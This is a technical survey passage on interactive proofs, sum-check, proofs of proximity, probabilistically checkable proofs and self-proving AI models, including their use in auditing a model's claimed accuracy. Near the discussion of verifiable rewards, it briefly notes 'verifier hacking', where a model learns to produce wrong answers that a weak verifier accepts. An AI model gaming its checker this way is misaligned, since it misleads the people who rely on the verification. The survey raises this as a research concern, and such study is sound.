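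### Adding a prover who has read everything

A verifier can often read less of the input if it can also question an untrusted prover that has read all of it. In an interactive proof of proximity, the verifier queries the input and exchanges messages with the prover. The verifier must accept an input that has the property when the prover is honest, and reject an input that is ε-far from the property whatever the prover does.

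Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, apply the idea to audits of AI models. Suppose a model's owner claims that 80% of its answers are correct, and a human expert has to mark each answer. An auditor wants to detect a true figure that is 5 percentage points off, and could proceed as follows:

- The auditor draws 12,000 random questions, and the owner sends back a mark for the model's answer to each.
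- The auditor rejects unless the share marked correct is within 1.25 points of 80%.
- The auditor marks 120 of the answers, chosen at random, and rejects if any mark differs from the owner's.

If only 75% of the model's answers are correct, the share of correct answers in the sample will very probably be no more than 76.25%. The owner has to report at least 78.75%, so they would have to falsify at least 2.5% of the marks. Checking 120 marks at random gives about a 95% chance of finding a false one. An auditor working alone would have to mark about 3,000 answers to detect the same gap.

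For a gap g, the amount of marking the auditor does grows like 1/g instead of 1/g², while the amount the owner does grows like 1/g². Couteau and colleagues proved that no protocol can improve on these rates. They also showed that, even with a prover, the number of questions the auditor has to draw from a real population grows like 1/g². If a program generates the questions, the auditor only has to generate the few it will mark, but the result then applies to real users only to the extent that the generated questions resemble theirs.

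The simple procedure works badly when honest experts disagree, as they sometimes do. If two experts disagree on 2% of answers, an honest owner would fail at least one of the 120 comparisons about 91% of the time. Couteau and colleagues give a different protocol that can detect any gap more than twice the average disagreement, which here means more than 4 points. The owner must fix the model before learning the questions, because the guarantee doesn't cover a model that changes during the audit.

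The theory covers much more than averages. Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson (2013), in *Interactive proofs of proximity*, proved that roughly √n queries and √n bits of messages are enough for every property in the class NC, which contains the properties that circuits of polynomial size can decide with depth at most a power of log n. The polynomial example is in NC, so with a prover's help the verifier reads about √n entries instead of half the table.

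The figure √n comes from a trade-off explained in Goldreich's digest. The parties first run an interactive proof that turns the claim "x has the property" into a claim about one value in an encoded version of x. The verifier doesn't need to read x for this step. An ordinary verifier would then read all of x and compute the value, but one that can read only part of x can only check that x is close to some string with that value, and a nearby string might have it by chance.

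The parties therefore choose a small distance η and produce about ηn log n such values in parallel, enough to make it unlikely that any string within distance η of x fits them all. With more help from the prover, the verifier needs about 1/η queries to detect that x is not close to any string that fits. Message length grows with ηn and the number of queries with 1/η, so their product stays near n. For a trillion entries, ignoring logarithmic factors, the verifier could make a million queries and receive about a million bits, or make 1,000 queries and receive about a billion bits.

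*Batch Verification and Proofs of Proximity with Polylog Overhead* (Rothblum and Rothblum, 2020) reduced the product's excess over n to a power of log n. Other researchers found an error in the protocol, which a June 2026 version repairs. Under a reasonable cryptographic assumption, the product can't fall much below n for every property in NC, which leaves little room for improvement.

The conversation between prover and verifier is hard to shorten. Rothblum and colleagues use a number of rounds that grows with log n. They proved that with any fixed number of rounds, some properties require queries and messages whose total grows like a power of n. A prover who can only send one document helps even less. Gur and Rothblum showed that for some properties, even a document as long as the input barely reduces how much the verifier must read.

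### What a tester needs from the work

A tester is useful only if someone has proved that work far from correct contains many small contradictions. Nobody has proved this for legal contracts. A contract can fail its purpose even if no two clauses conflict, and any conflicts may all involve a single definition.

The reviewer also needs to be able to open the work at any place and understand what is there. A list entry makes sense alone, but a paragraph from the middle of a long argument may depend on the twenty pages before it, and reading those takes up the time that sampling was meant to save. The party under review also must not choose the excerpts.

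Finally, rare faults have to be tolerable. A library catalogue is still useful if 1% of its cards are misfiled, but one bad clause can make a contract worthless. The error rates that Couteau and colleagues audit meet all these conditions, because a few wrong answers hardly change a rate. For the same reason, such an audit would almost certainly miss a model's disastrous failures if they occurred on only one question in a million.

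## Interactive proofs: questioning the prover at random points

A tester that samples its input will usually miss a single error, but an interactive proof can expose one because the verifier questions a prover about the computation as a whole. The verifier reads the entire input but takes far fewer than T steps, and soundness holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff proposed interactive proofs in the mid-1980s, and László Babai independently proposed another version. Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* presents the problem as a fable. King Arthur, the verifier, orders the wizard Merlin, the prover, to seat his knights around a table so that no enemies sit side by side. Merlin sees at once that this is impossible, but he knows no short written proof of this, and Arthur can't check every arrangement.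 Arthur locks Merlin in a cave, where he stays until December 1989, when theorists find a way for him to prove his claim.

### What questions add

Interaction helps only when the verifier's questions depend on coin flips that the prover hasn't seen yet. If the prover could predict the questions, it could write out the whole conversation in advance, and the verifier could check that text as an ordinary certificate.

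Suppose a prover has two lists of friendships, each among 100 people, and claims that the lists don't match, meaning that no renaming of the people turns one list into the other. A renaming that did so would prove that the lists match. No known kind of written proof that they don't match is always short, but Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found a way to prove it by having a verifier question the prover. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the lists, renames the people at random, and asks the prover which list the result came from. If the lists don't match, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they match, the renamed list gives no clue to the coin flip, so the prover can only guess. A false claim survives twenty rounds with a probability of about one in a million.

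This verifier has to keep its coin flips secret. In Babai's version of interactive proofs, the prover sees each flip as soon as the verifier makes it. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser later proved that both versions can verify the same claims. A verifier can therefore work without secret flips, as long as the prover has to commit to each answer before it sees the next flip.

### From logic to polynomials

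The breakthrough of 1989 depended on arithmetisation, which means rewriting a logical formula as a polynomial. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the rules are:

- NOT x becomes 1 − x.
- x AND y becomes xy.
- x OR y becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y).

The polynomial agrees with the formula whenever the variables are 0 or 1. It also has values at other numbers, such as x = 5, which mean nothing in logic but give the verifier many more points to ask about. The sum of the polynomial's values over all inputs of 0s and 1s is the number of inputs that make the formula true. Merlin's claim that no seating exists then becomes the claim that this sum is 0.

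The verifier and prover calculate in a finite field. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for a prime p, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by p. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division (except by 0) work as usual, every result stays below p, and nothing has to be rounded.

A nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable is zero at no more than d points. Two different polynomials of degree at most d therefore agree at no more than d points, since their difference is zero wherever they agree. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this to several variables. It states that two different polynomials of total degree at most d, over a field of p elements, agree at a random point with probability at most d/p. So, as *SUMCHECK Quickie* (2023) says, two low-degree polynomials over a large field are either identical or different almost everywhere.

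Any table of values can benefit from this property. Take a table with the four entries 3, 1, 4 and 1, at the positions (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Exactly one polynomial passes through these values and uses no power of x or y above the first:

3(1 − x)(1 − y) + (1 − x)y + 4x(1 − y) + xy.

This is a low-degree extension of the table. Modulo 101, it has values at 101 × 101 = 10,201 points. Changing the last entry from 1 to 2 adds xy to the polynomial, which changes its value wherever neither x nor y is 0, or at 10,000 of the 10,201 points. A change to one entry of the table therefore shows up at about 98% of the points, so asking about a random point will probably reveal it.

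### The sum-check protocol

On 13 December 1989 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan emailed a new protocol to about three dozen colleagues. Its general form, now known as the sum-check protocol, lets a verifier confirm a sum with 2^k terms in k rounds. The prover claims that a polynomial g in k variables, with degree at most d in each, adds up to H over all inputs of 0s and 1s. The parties then proceed as follows:

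- The prover sends a polynomial in the first variable alone, supposedly g summed over all the other variables.
- The verifier checks that the polynomial has degree at most d and that its values at 0 and 1 add up to H.
- The verifier draws a random number r from the field and sends it to the prover. The polynomial's value at r becomes the claimed sum for g with its first variable fixed at r.
- They repeat this for each remaining variable. At the end every variable has a random value, and the verifier computes g at that one point and compares it with the last claimed value.

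For example, consider the formula (x OR y) AND (NOT x OR z). Four of its eight inputs make it true. Its polynomial is

g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x + xz).

The prover claims that the sum is 4, and both parties calculate modulo 101.

1. The prover sends 2 + x − x². Its values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 2, which add up to 4 as they should. The verifier draws x = 5, where the polynomial equals −18, or 83 modulo 101.
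2. The prover sends 86 + 12y. The values at 0 and 1 are 86 and 98, and their sum, 184, equals 83 modulo 101. The verifier draws y = 10, where the polynomial equals 206, or 4.
3. The prover sends 39 + 27z. The values at 0 and 1 are 39 and 66, which add up to 105, or 4. The verifier draws z = 3, where the polynomial equals 120, or 19.

The verifier now computes g(5, 10, 3) itself and gets (−35) × 11 = −385, which is also 19 modulo 101, so it accepts.

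Suppose a dishonest prover claims that five inputs make the formula true. It can't send the true polynomial in round 1, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 4 instead of 5. It has to send a different polynomial and defend a false value from then on. The table shows one such attempt with the same random numbers.

| Round | True polynomial | Polynomial sent | Random number | True value | Claimed value |
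|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + x − x² | 2 + 2x − x² | 5 | 83 | 88 |
| 2 | 86 + 12y | 86 + 17y | 10 | 4 | 54 |
| 3 | 39 + 27z | 39 + 77z | 3 | 19 | 68 |

Every polynomial this prover sends passes the check at 0 and 1. But the verifier calculates g(5, 10, 3) itself and gets 19, not 68, so it rejects.

The prover would have escaped if one of the random numbers had fallen where the false polynomial agrees with the true one. It could then have answered honestly from that point on. In this attempt the polynomials agree only at 0, so the chance of escape is about 3%. In general, two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d of the p numbers in the field, so a false claim survives all k rounds with probability at most

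k × d / p.

Here that is 3 × 2/101, or about 6%. The parties can make it negligible by choosing a larger prime. With p = 2^61 − 1, a common choice, the bound is below 10^−17. The prime also has to be larger than any possible sum, because the claims "4" and "105" are the same modulo 101.

A sum over 30 variables, each either 0 or 1, has more than a billion terms. If the degree is 2 in each variable, the prover sends three numbers per round, or 90 in all, and the verifier evaluates g once. The bound on the chance that the verifier accepts is the same for every false sum, so the prover gains nothing by miscounting one input in a billion instead of half of them.

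### IP = PSPACE, and a prover with too much to do

IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier. Before 1989, Babai thought that IP might not contain all of coNP, partly because Fortnow and Sipser had shown that such proofs can fail when every party may consult an oracle. The new protocol showed that IP contains all of coNP and much more. Theorists then raced to determine exactly what IP contains, and on 26 December, thirteen days after the first message, Adi Shamir announced by email that IP = PSPACE.

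PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with an amount of memory polynomial in n, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a game that lasts n moves. The player can do this if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a move, and so on, ending in a win. Shamir turned each "there is" into a sum over 0 and 1 and each "for every" into a product. Each product doubles the degree of the polynomial, which would soon make it too long to send. He avoided this by renaming the variables along the way, so that no variable passes through more than two products. The resulting numbers can have exponentially many digits, so the prover picks a suitable prime and the parties work with remainders after division by it.

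IP can't be larger than PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can compute the best possible prover's chance of success. An efficient verifier can check any claim in PSPACE if someone can play the prover.

This condition is severe because the prover may have to add up all the terms to find its first message in the sum-check protocol, and with 300 variables there are about 10^90 of them. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the honest prover in these early protocols takes more than polynomial time even when the original computation needs very little memory and finishes quickly. A company that rents out computers could not use such a protocol to prove that it had run a customer's job correctly.

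Babai saw a use for the early protocols in checking programs. Suppose a program is claimed to compute the permanent, a sum over all ways to choose one entry from each row and column of a square table. The program can serve as the prover, because the verifier needs only its answers on other tables to check its answer on a given table. This meets the definition of a checker that Blum and Kannan had proposed.

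### Doubly-efficient proofs

In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum found an interactive proof whose honest prover needs only polynomial time for any polynomial-time computation. They subtitled their paper "Interactive Proofs for Muggles", after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books, to contrast their prover with Merlin. Such proofs are usually called doubly efficient because, as Jin (2024) explains in *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems*, the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in nearly linear time.

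The computation has to be a layered circuit of size S and depth D. After arithmetisation, every gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below it. The parties replace each layer's list of values with its low-degree extension. Starting at the output, they reduce a claim about one layer to a claim about a single point of the next layer's extension, so the verifier doesn't have to check every gate.

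Let V_i be the extension of the values in layer i, counting down from the output. The value of gate z in that layer is

V_i(z) = Σ add_i(z, b, c) · (V_{i+1}(b) + V_{i+1}(c)) + mult_i(z, b, c) · V_{i+1}(b) · V_{i+1}(c),

where the sum runs over all pairs of gates b and c in the layer below. The function add_i equals 1 if gate z adds gates b and c, and 0 otherwise, while mult_i does the same for multiplication. For each gate z, only one term of the sum is not zero. The extensions of add_i and mult_i make the equation meaningful at other points too, and the parties handle each layer as follows:

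- The prover has claimed a value for V_i at some point. The parties run the sum-check protocol on the sum above.
- At the end of it, the verifier needs the values of V_{i+1} at two random points, b and c. It can't compute them without doing the work, so the prover supplies them.
- To avoid having twice as many claims at every layer, the parties draw a line through the two points. The prover sends the polynomial that V_{i+1} follows along this line, and the verifier checks that it gives the two supplied values.
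- The verifier picks a random point on the line. The claimed value of V_{i+1} there is the claim for the next layer.

The 1989 team had already used the line in the same way, to merge claims about two permanents into one. If either of the prover's values is false, its polynomial along the line must be false too, so the polynomial probably gives a false value at a random point.

After D layers, the parties reach the input, and the remaining claim is about the value of the input's own extension at one point. The verifier computes that value from the n numbers it was given. If the prover's original output was false, this remaining claim is very probably false too, and the verifier detects the mismatch.

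The protocol saves the verifier a lot of work when the circuit is wide and shallow. For example, a circuit might have 30 layers of about a million gates each. A label for a gate has 20 bits, so each layer takes 40 rounds of sum-check with three numbers per round, followed by 21 numbers for the line. The prover sends about 4,200 numbers to prove a computation with 30 million gates. If the arithmetic is done modulo 2^61 − 1, the verifier accepts a false output with probability of roughly 10^−15.

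The 2008 paper bounds the verifier's time by (n + D) times a power of log S. The full version that Goldwasser and colleagues published in 2017 gives a looser bound, n times a power of D and log S. In both versions, the prover's time is polynomial in S and its messages have a total length of D times a power of log S. Later researchers made the prover much faster. According to *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014), the best provers of this kind took only a constant or logarithmic factor longer than the original computation. Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Justin Thaler built the first working implementation in 2012.

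The only information the verifier needs about the circuit is the values of add_i and mult_i at a few random points. If a short program describes the wiring, the verifier can compute these values quickly without reading the circuit. If the circuit is irregular, the verifier spends time polynomial in S on it before the input is known and stores a short summary. It can use the summary for only one proof, because reusing it would compromise soundness, even on a different input.

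The verifier has to read the whole input. Changing one input number changes the extension at almost every point, so a verifier that skipped an entry couldn't compute the value it needs for the last comparison. If a trusted party has already encoded the input, the verifier can look up this value and avoid the factor n. Otherwise, it can read less only by accepting inputs that are merely close to correct, as in an interactive proof of proximity.

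### Fewer rounds

The 30-layer example takes about 1,200 rounds, and the parties have to wait for each other in every one. In 2016 Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum reduced the number of rounds to a constant for a large class of computations. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) summarises this class as computations that take polynomial time and sublinear memory, meaning memory that grows more slowly than n. Depth doesn't matter here, so the protocol also covers long computations in which each step depends on the one before.

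The prover in this protocol records the contents of the computer's memory at, say, 100 moments during the run. This splits the claim about the whole run into 100 claims about shorter stretches, each from one snapshot to the next. The snapshots have to be small, which is why the memory limit matters. If the final answer is false, at least one of the shorter claims is false, but possibly only one. A verifier who checked one claim at random would then miss the false one 99% of the time, and checking all 100 separately would cancel the time saved.

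Reingold and his co-authors found a way to check the whole batch together with much less than 100 times the work of checking one claim. Their method requires proofs in which the prover has only one acceptable message at each point. If the prover sends any other message, the verifier will probably catch it, even when the claim is true. The method splits the computation repeatedly, shortening the claims until the verifier can check them itself. Work on more efficient batching continues, and Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs*.

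### Models trained to prove their answers

In all these protocols, the honest prover is a program that somebody wrote. Amit and her co-authors asked whether an AI model could learn to be the prover. A user can't tell from test scores whether a model's answer to a particular question is right, even if the model answers 90% of similar questions correctly. Amit and her co-authors therefore define a self-proving model, which gives an answer and then convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is correct.

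The definition combines a guarantee about the verifier with one about the model. The verifier's guarantee, soundness, holds for every question and every model, so no amount of training can produce a model that reliably passes off wrong answers. The model's success rate is only an average over questions. If a model convinces the verifier on a fraction β of typical questions, and the verifier accepts a false answer with probability at most s, then at least a fraction β − s of the model's answers are correct.

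Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train such a model:

- **Transcript learning.** The trainers collect conversations in which an honest prover convinces the verifier, and train the model to reproduce the prover's side. This requires an honest prover that can run in a reasonable time, as in a doubly-efficient proof.
- **Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback.** The model writes its own answers and proofs, and the trainers adjust it towards the ones that the verifier accepts. They need no honest prover, but the model must already succeed some of the time, or there is nothing to reinforce.

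When running an honest prover would take too long, the trainers may be able to start with a proof and construct a question to fit it. For example, they can multiply two primes and ask for the factors of the product. The model may then learn patterns specific to the procedure that generated the questions instead of a general skill.

They tested both methods on finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 92 and 78, the model should answer 2 and supply two more whole numbers, −11 and 13, as proof. The verifier checks that 2 divides both inputs and that −11 × 92 + 13 × 78 = 2. Any number that divides both 92 and 78 also divides this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 2. The model was small, with 6.3 million parameters, and the test used 1,000 pairs not in its training data.

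| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Training on verifier feedback took four million iterations to reach its result, compared with 100,000 for training on the transcripts. The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, the classical method for finding common divisors. Models trained on these steps also proved answers that needed more steps than the training examples had shown, so they had learned to do more than carry out the listed steps.

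The experiment shows that a small network can learn to write certificates, but it doesn't test interaction. The verifier asks no questions, receives one message, and never accepts a wrong answer. The certificate also saves little work, since Euclid's algorithm finds the divisor quickly. Answering random questions about a long computation would be harder for a network. If a model produced each of the 4,200 numbers in the 30-layer example correctly with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, it would get the whole proof right only about 1.5% of the time. For such proofs, the model would do better to run an ordinary program as the prover.

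The method also needs a separately trained model for each kind of question. The proof that transcript learning works assumes concavity, a mathematical condition that neural networks generally don't satisfy. No one has yet proved that verifier feedback works.

Training with automatic checks has nevertheless become common. Late in 2024, the developers of Tülu 3, a language model, introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers to mathematics problems and other tasks. Amit and colleagues regard this technique as an implementation of their method, and researchers have since applied the technique to medical reasoning and robotics. But in *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture at MIT, Paradise (2026) acknowledged that the verifiers in this work have rarely been provably sound. A program that compares a final number with an answer key can't check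 answers to questions outside the key, and a program that runs a few tests on code may accept code that fails on other inputs.

Paradise listed several next steps, including verifiers based on Lean and a single model that can satisfy many verifiers. He also plans to study verifiers that are sound only on average. These would be easier to build, but a model trained against one might learn to find wrong answers that the verifier accepts, a problem he calls verifier hacking. Other researchers train the verifier along with the prover, but a trained verifier has no proven soundness. In one such project, a small language model judges a larger one's answers, with the aim of making them easier for people to follow.

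### What the protocols require

The parties to an interactive proof must agree on the exact circuit, down to each gate, before the prover makes its claim. The proof then shows that the output follows from the circuit and the input. If the circuit doesn't do what its designer intended, the verifier will still accept the wrong result. And where a step consists of a lawyer's judgement about a clause, nobody can write down the gates, so there is no polynomial for the verifier to query.

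The arithmetic also has to be exact. Computers usually store fractions with limited precision, and adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in a different order can change the last digit. People rarely care about such a small difference, but a finite field has no measure of closeness (4 is no nearer to 5 than to 90), so an honest prover whose machine rounds differently from the specification will fail. The designers have to replace the fractions with whole numbers and include every rounding step in the circuit, which makes it larger.

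Finally, the prover must not be able to predict the questions. Suppose the dishonest prover that claimed a count of five had known that the verifier's first number would be 5. It could have sent 25 + 57x − x². The values at 0 and 1 are 25 and 81, which add up to 106, or 5 modulo 101, so the polynomial passes the check. At x = 5 it equals 83 modulo 101, the true value. The prover could then have answered every later question honestly, and the verifier would have accepted the false count. A prover can cheat the same way if the connection breaks after the first round and the verifier starts again with the same random numbers.

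## Probabilistically checkable proofs: rewriting a proof so that a few places suffice

In an interactive proof, the verifier reads every message, and the prover has to be there to answer. A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, replaces the prover with a document that lists the answers to all the questions the verifier might ask. The verifier picks a few questions at random and reads only the answers to those.

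The protocol for showing that two lists of friendships don't match converts easily into a fixed document, as Wu shows in *PCP (i)*. Among 100 people there are 4,950 pairs, so there are 2^4950 possible lists. For each one, the document has a bit recording which of the two original lists it matches. The verifier flips a coin to choose one of the original lists, renames the people in it and reads the bit for the result. The document is 2^4950 bits long, but its answers can't change in response to earlier questions. An efficient verifier questioning one live prover can check the claims in PSPACE and no others. Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, proved that with a fixed document it can check any claim that has an exponentially long certificate, which is apparently a much larger class.

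*Probabilistic Checking of Proofs* (Arora and Safra, 1998) introduced the notation PCP(r, q) for problems with a polynomial-time verifier that uses on the order of r random bits and reads on the order of q bits of the document. The verifier always accepts a true claim when given the right document, and it accepts a false claim with probability below 1/2, whatever the document contains.

The number of random bits also limits the document's length. With R random bits, the verifier has only 2^R possible sets of questions, so the document never needs more than q × 2^R places. Keeping this bound polynomial in n limits the verifier to a number of random bits proportional to log n.

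### The table of steps

To turn a computation into such a document, the prover starts with a full record of the run, classically a table with a row for each time step and a column for each memory cell. If the machine works on one cell at a time and moves only to neighbouring cells, each entry depends on three entries in the row above. The same small rule then applies across the whole table, and the run is correct exactly when every patch of the table satisfies it.

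A record of every memory cell at every step has a billion entries for a computation of a million steps on a thousand cells. Babai and colleagues wanted a shorter record because they thought squaring the length of a 15,000-page proof was too much. They kept one entry per step, containing the contents of the processor, the item it exchanged with memory, and the time when it last used the same memory register. Sorting the entries by time shows whether each step follows from the one before. Sorting them by time of last use shows whether each item read matches the item last written there. A fixed network of comparisons can do both sorts, and the record of its work is a colouring of a fixed graph in which only certain colours may be neighbours. The length of this record is close to the number of steps, T, instead of T times the size of the memory.

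In either format, a dishonest prover can defend a false claim by breaking the rule in one patch. As with the million-line write-up, a verifier who checks a few random patches will almost certainly miss that patch.

### Error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code turns a message into a longer codeword, so that the codewords of any two different messages differ in many places. Engineers use these codes to recover data from scratched discs and noisy radio links, and PCPs use them to magnify small differences.

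Of these codes, the Hadamard code produces the longest codewords. A codeword has one bit for every subset of the places in the message, and that bit is the sum of the message bits in those places, with 1 + 1 = 0. A three-bit message has eight subsets of places, which can be written in order from 000 to 111, with a 1 marking each place in the subset. The codeword of 101 is then 01011010, and the codeword of 100 is 00001111. The one-bit difference between these messages changes four of the codeword's eight bits.

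The codewords of any two different messages differ in exactly half of their places. If the messages differ at position i, each subset that omits i can be paired with the same subset plus i. Adding i changes one message's sum and not the other's, so the two sums differ for exactly one subset in each pair. Hadamard codewords are also the linear functions from the section on property testing, so the verifier can use the linearity test and self-correction on them.

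Encoding the table of steps is not enough, because a dishonest prover can correctly encode a table with one broken rule. The result is far from the encoding of any correct table, but a false claim has no correct table to compare it with, so the verifier sees only a valid codeword. The document must therefore be written so that one broken rule also makes many of the verifier's possible checks fail.

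### The Hadamard proof in full

The simplest complete PCP is for systems of quadratic equations whose variables are all 0 or 1. *More Hardness of Approximation, Proof of PCP Mini* (Wu and Bun, 2023) covers it. Any circuit translates into such a system. Each gate's output becomes a variable. For a gate with inputs x and y and output z, AND becomes z = xy and OR becomes (1 − x)(1 − y) + z = 1. One more equation sets the circuit's final output to 1.

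For example, take these four equations:

- ab + cd = 1
- bc = 0
- ab + bd = 0
- d = 0

The first three equations come from Bun, who gives the solution a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, d = 1. The fourth, added here, makes the system unsolvable, because with d = 0 the first equation requires ab = 1 and the third requires ab = 0. A dishonest prover who claims a solution exists can still satisfy all but one equation. The values 1, 1, 0, 1 break only the fourth, and 1, 1, 0, 0 break only the third.

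The document consists of two tables. The short table is the Hadamard codeword of the four values, with 2^4 = 16 bits. The long table is the codeword of all sixteen products of two variables, from aa to dd, counting bd and db separately. It has 2^16 = 65,536 bits, one for each possible sum of products. (A single variable also counts as a product, since dd = d when d is 0 or 1.)

The verifier first runs the linearity test, which reads three bits of each table. A table that usually passes is close to a codeword. When the verifier later needs an entry that the prover may have corrupted, it uses self-correction, which adds two entries at random positions.

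The next test compares the two tables, because the long table might encode sixteen bits that are not the products of any four values. Suppose the prover uses 1, 1, 0, 0 in the short table but encodes 1 for bd in the long table, where the true product is 0. The sixteen bits now satisfy all four equations. To catch this, the verifier picks two random subsets r and s of the variables, reads the sum of each from the short table and multiplies the two sums. The result should equal the sum of all products with one factor from r and the other from s, which the verifier reads from the long table. In this example the two differ exactly when r contains b and s contains d, which happens a quarter of the time.

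No other forgery is more likely to escape detection. Bun arranges the errors in the products in a square table with at least one nonzero entry. As in Freivalds' test for matrix multiplication, a random s leaves a nonzero sum in at least one row with probability at least 1/2. A random r then picks out an odd number of those rows with probability 1/2, in which case the comparison fails.

If the long table contains the products of actual values, those values must break at least one equation. The verifier picks a random subset of the equations and adds them. For instance, the first and third equations add to cd + bd = 1, because ab appears twice and cancels. The verifier looks up cd + bd in the long table and compares it with 1. For the values 1, 1, 0, 0 the entry is 0, so the test fails. With these values, it fails for every subset that includes the broken third equation, which is half of all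 subsets. If several equations are broken, the test fails whenever the subset contains an odd number of them, which also happens half the time.

One round of the tests reads 12 bits: six for linearity, four for comparing the tables and two for the equations. If either table is more than 5% away from every codeword, the linearity test rejects with probability above 5%. Otherwise, each bit the verifier looks up is wrong with probability at most 5%. The comparison looks up four bits, so it still detects false products with probability at least 25% − 20% = 5%. The equation test looks up two, so it detects a broken equation with probability at least 50% − 10% = 40%. So a false claim fails each round with probability at least 5%, and sixty rounds, which read 720 bits, detect it about 95% of the time, even if there are a billion equations.

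The document is impractically long. With n variables, the long table has 2^(n²) bits, so 20 variables require about 10^120 bits, far more than the number of particles in the visible universe. The verifier also needs about n² random bits to pick a place in the table, and it still reads all the equations.

### Shorter documents from polynomials

Low-degree extensions, which the previous section used for interactive proofs, give a much shorter code. Suppose a table of steps has a million entries, each labelled with three coordinates from 0 to 99. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 99 in each coordinate passes through all the entries. Evaluating it at every point modulo the prime 10,007 gives about 10^12 values, whereas the Hadamard codeword for a million bits would have 2^1,000,000. Two different polynomials of this kind have total degree at most 297, so they agree on less than 3% of the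 points. Babai and colleagues chose the number and range of the coordinates so that the encoding of a table of length N has length only about N^(1+ε), for any fixed ε above zero.

The verifier first has to confirm that the values in the document come from a polynomial of low degree d. Reading a few values along a line isn't enough, since any d + 1 values fit some polynomial of degree d. The prover therefore adds a second table giving the polynomial that the values should follow along each line. The verifier picks a random line and a random point on it, and checks that the line's polynomial gives the value recorded at that point. *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2026) states that if this low-degree test fails with a small enough probability δ, the recorded values differ from those of a low-degree polynomial in at most a fraction 4δ of places.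 This result requires a field larger than a constant times d³, which would be bigger than the field in the example.

The rules of the table also become polynomials. From the polynomial for the entries, the verifier can compute another polynomial, P, that is zero at every cell where the rule holds. If the table breaks the rule once, P is nonzero at one cell out of a million, and checking random cells would miss it. But algebra offers a certificate that P is zero at all the cells. With a single coordinate, a polynomial is zero at 0, 1, ..., 99 exactly when it is a multiple of

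Z(x) = x(x − 1)(x − 2) ... (x − 99).

So the prover also writes out the values of the quotient Q, and the verifier checks that P(x) = Q(x)·Z(x) at a random x from the whole field. If the table breaks even one rule, the two sides are different low-degree polynomials whatever Q the prover chooses, so they disagree at almost every x. With three coordinates, the identity has three quotients, and the verifier also has to test that they have low degree. Babai and colleagues used the sum-check protocol for this step, with all the prover's possible answers written out in advance. Amireddy and colleagues credit the simpler certificate based on quotients to Ben-Sasson and Sudan, and to their own earlier work.

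By now the verifier reads only a constant number of places, but some of those places are long. In the example, the entry for one line has 298 numbers of 14 bits each, or about 4,000 bits. Arora and Safra avoided reading such entries by composition, which uses one PCP inside another. For every outcome of the verifier's coin flips, the prover adds a small inner PCP showing that the long entries would pass the test, and the verifier checks the inner PCP instead. The inner claim is so short that its proof can be much longer than the claim itself. A Hadamard proof for k variables has about 2^(k²) bits, which is at most n if k is at most the square root of log n (to base 2).

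Arora and Safra reduced the number of bits read to roughly the square root of log n. Others soon noticed that the same techniques gave (log log n)², and in 1992 Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy reduced it to a constant. Amireddy and colleagues now get a constant without composition, by encoding the long entries in two further layers of codes. Their verifier and the honest prover each take about a page of pseudocode, and a formal version of the proof exists in Lean.

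### The PCP theorem

The result of 1992 is the PCP theorem:

NP = PCP(log n, 1).

Every claim with an ordinary certificate of polynomial length also has a PCP of polynomial length. The verifier flips a number of coins proportional to log n and reads a constant number of bits, however long the original certificate was. It catches a false claim at least half the time, even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

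The verifier can't manage with much less randomness, as Reyzin explains in *Verifying Membership in NP-languages, or How to Avoid Reading Long Proofs* (1996). With fewer coin flips, it could only ever ask about far fewer than n places. Someone could then solve problems in NP by trying every possible content of those places, far faster than most theorists believe possible.

In 1997 Johan Håstad showed that a verifier can read just three bits of the document and check only whether their sum is odd or even, as the test requires. For any ε above zero, such a verifier accepts the right document with probability at least 1 − ε and a false claim with probability at most 1/2 + ε. Repeating the test 20 times means reading 60 bits and reduces the chance of accepting a false claim to about one in a million.

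Neither figure leaves much room for improvement. A document of random bits passes such checks half the time on average, so the error can't fall below 1/2. The checks are linear equations, and a computer can quickly find out whether a system of linear equations has a solution, so if the verifier always accepted the right document, P would equal NP. A verifier that instead reads three bits and checks whether at least one of three conditions on them holds can always accept the right document, but its error rises to 7/8 + ε.

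### Gap amplification

Each outcome of a PCP verifier's coin flips amounts to a condition on a few bits of the document. The PCP theorem can therefore be read as a guarantee that any list of such conditions can be rewritten efficiently into a new list with two properties. If some document meets all the old conditions, some document meets all the new ones. If no document meets all the old conditions, every document breaks at least a constant fraction of the new ones.

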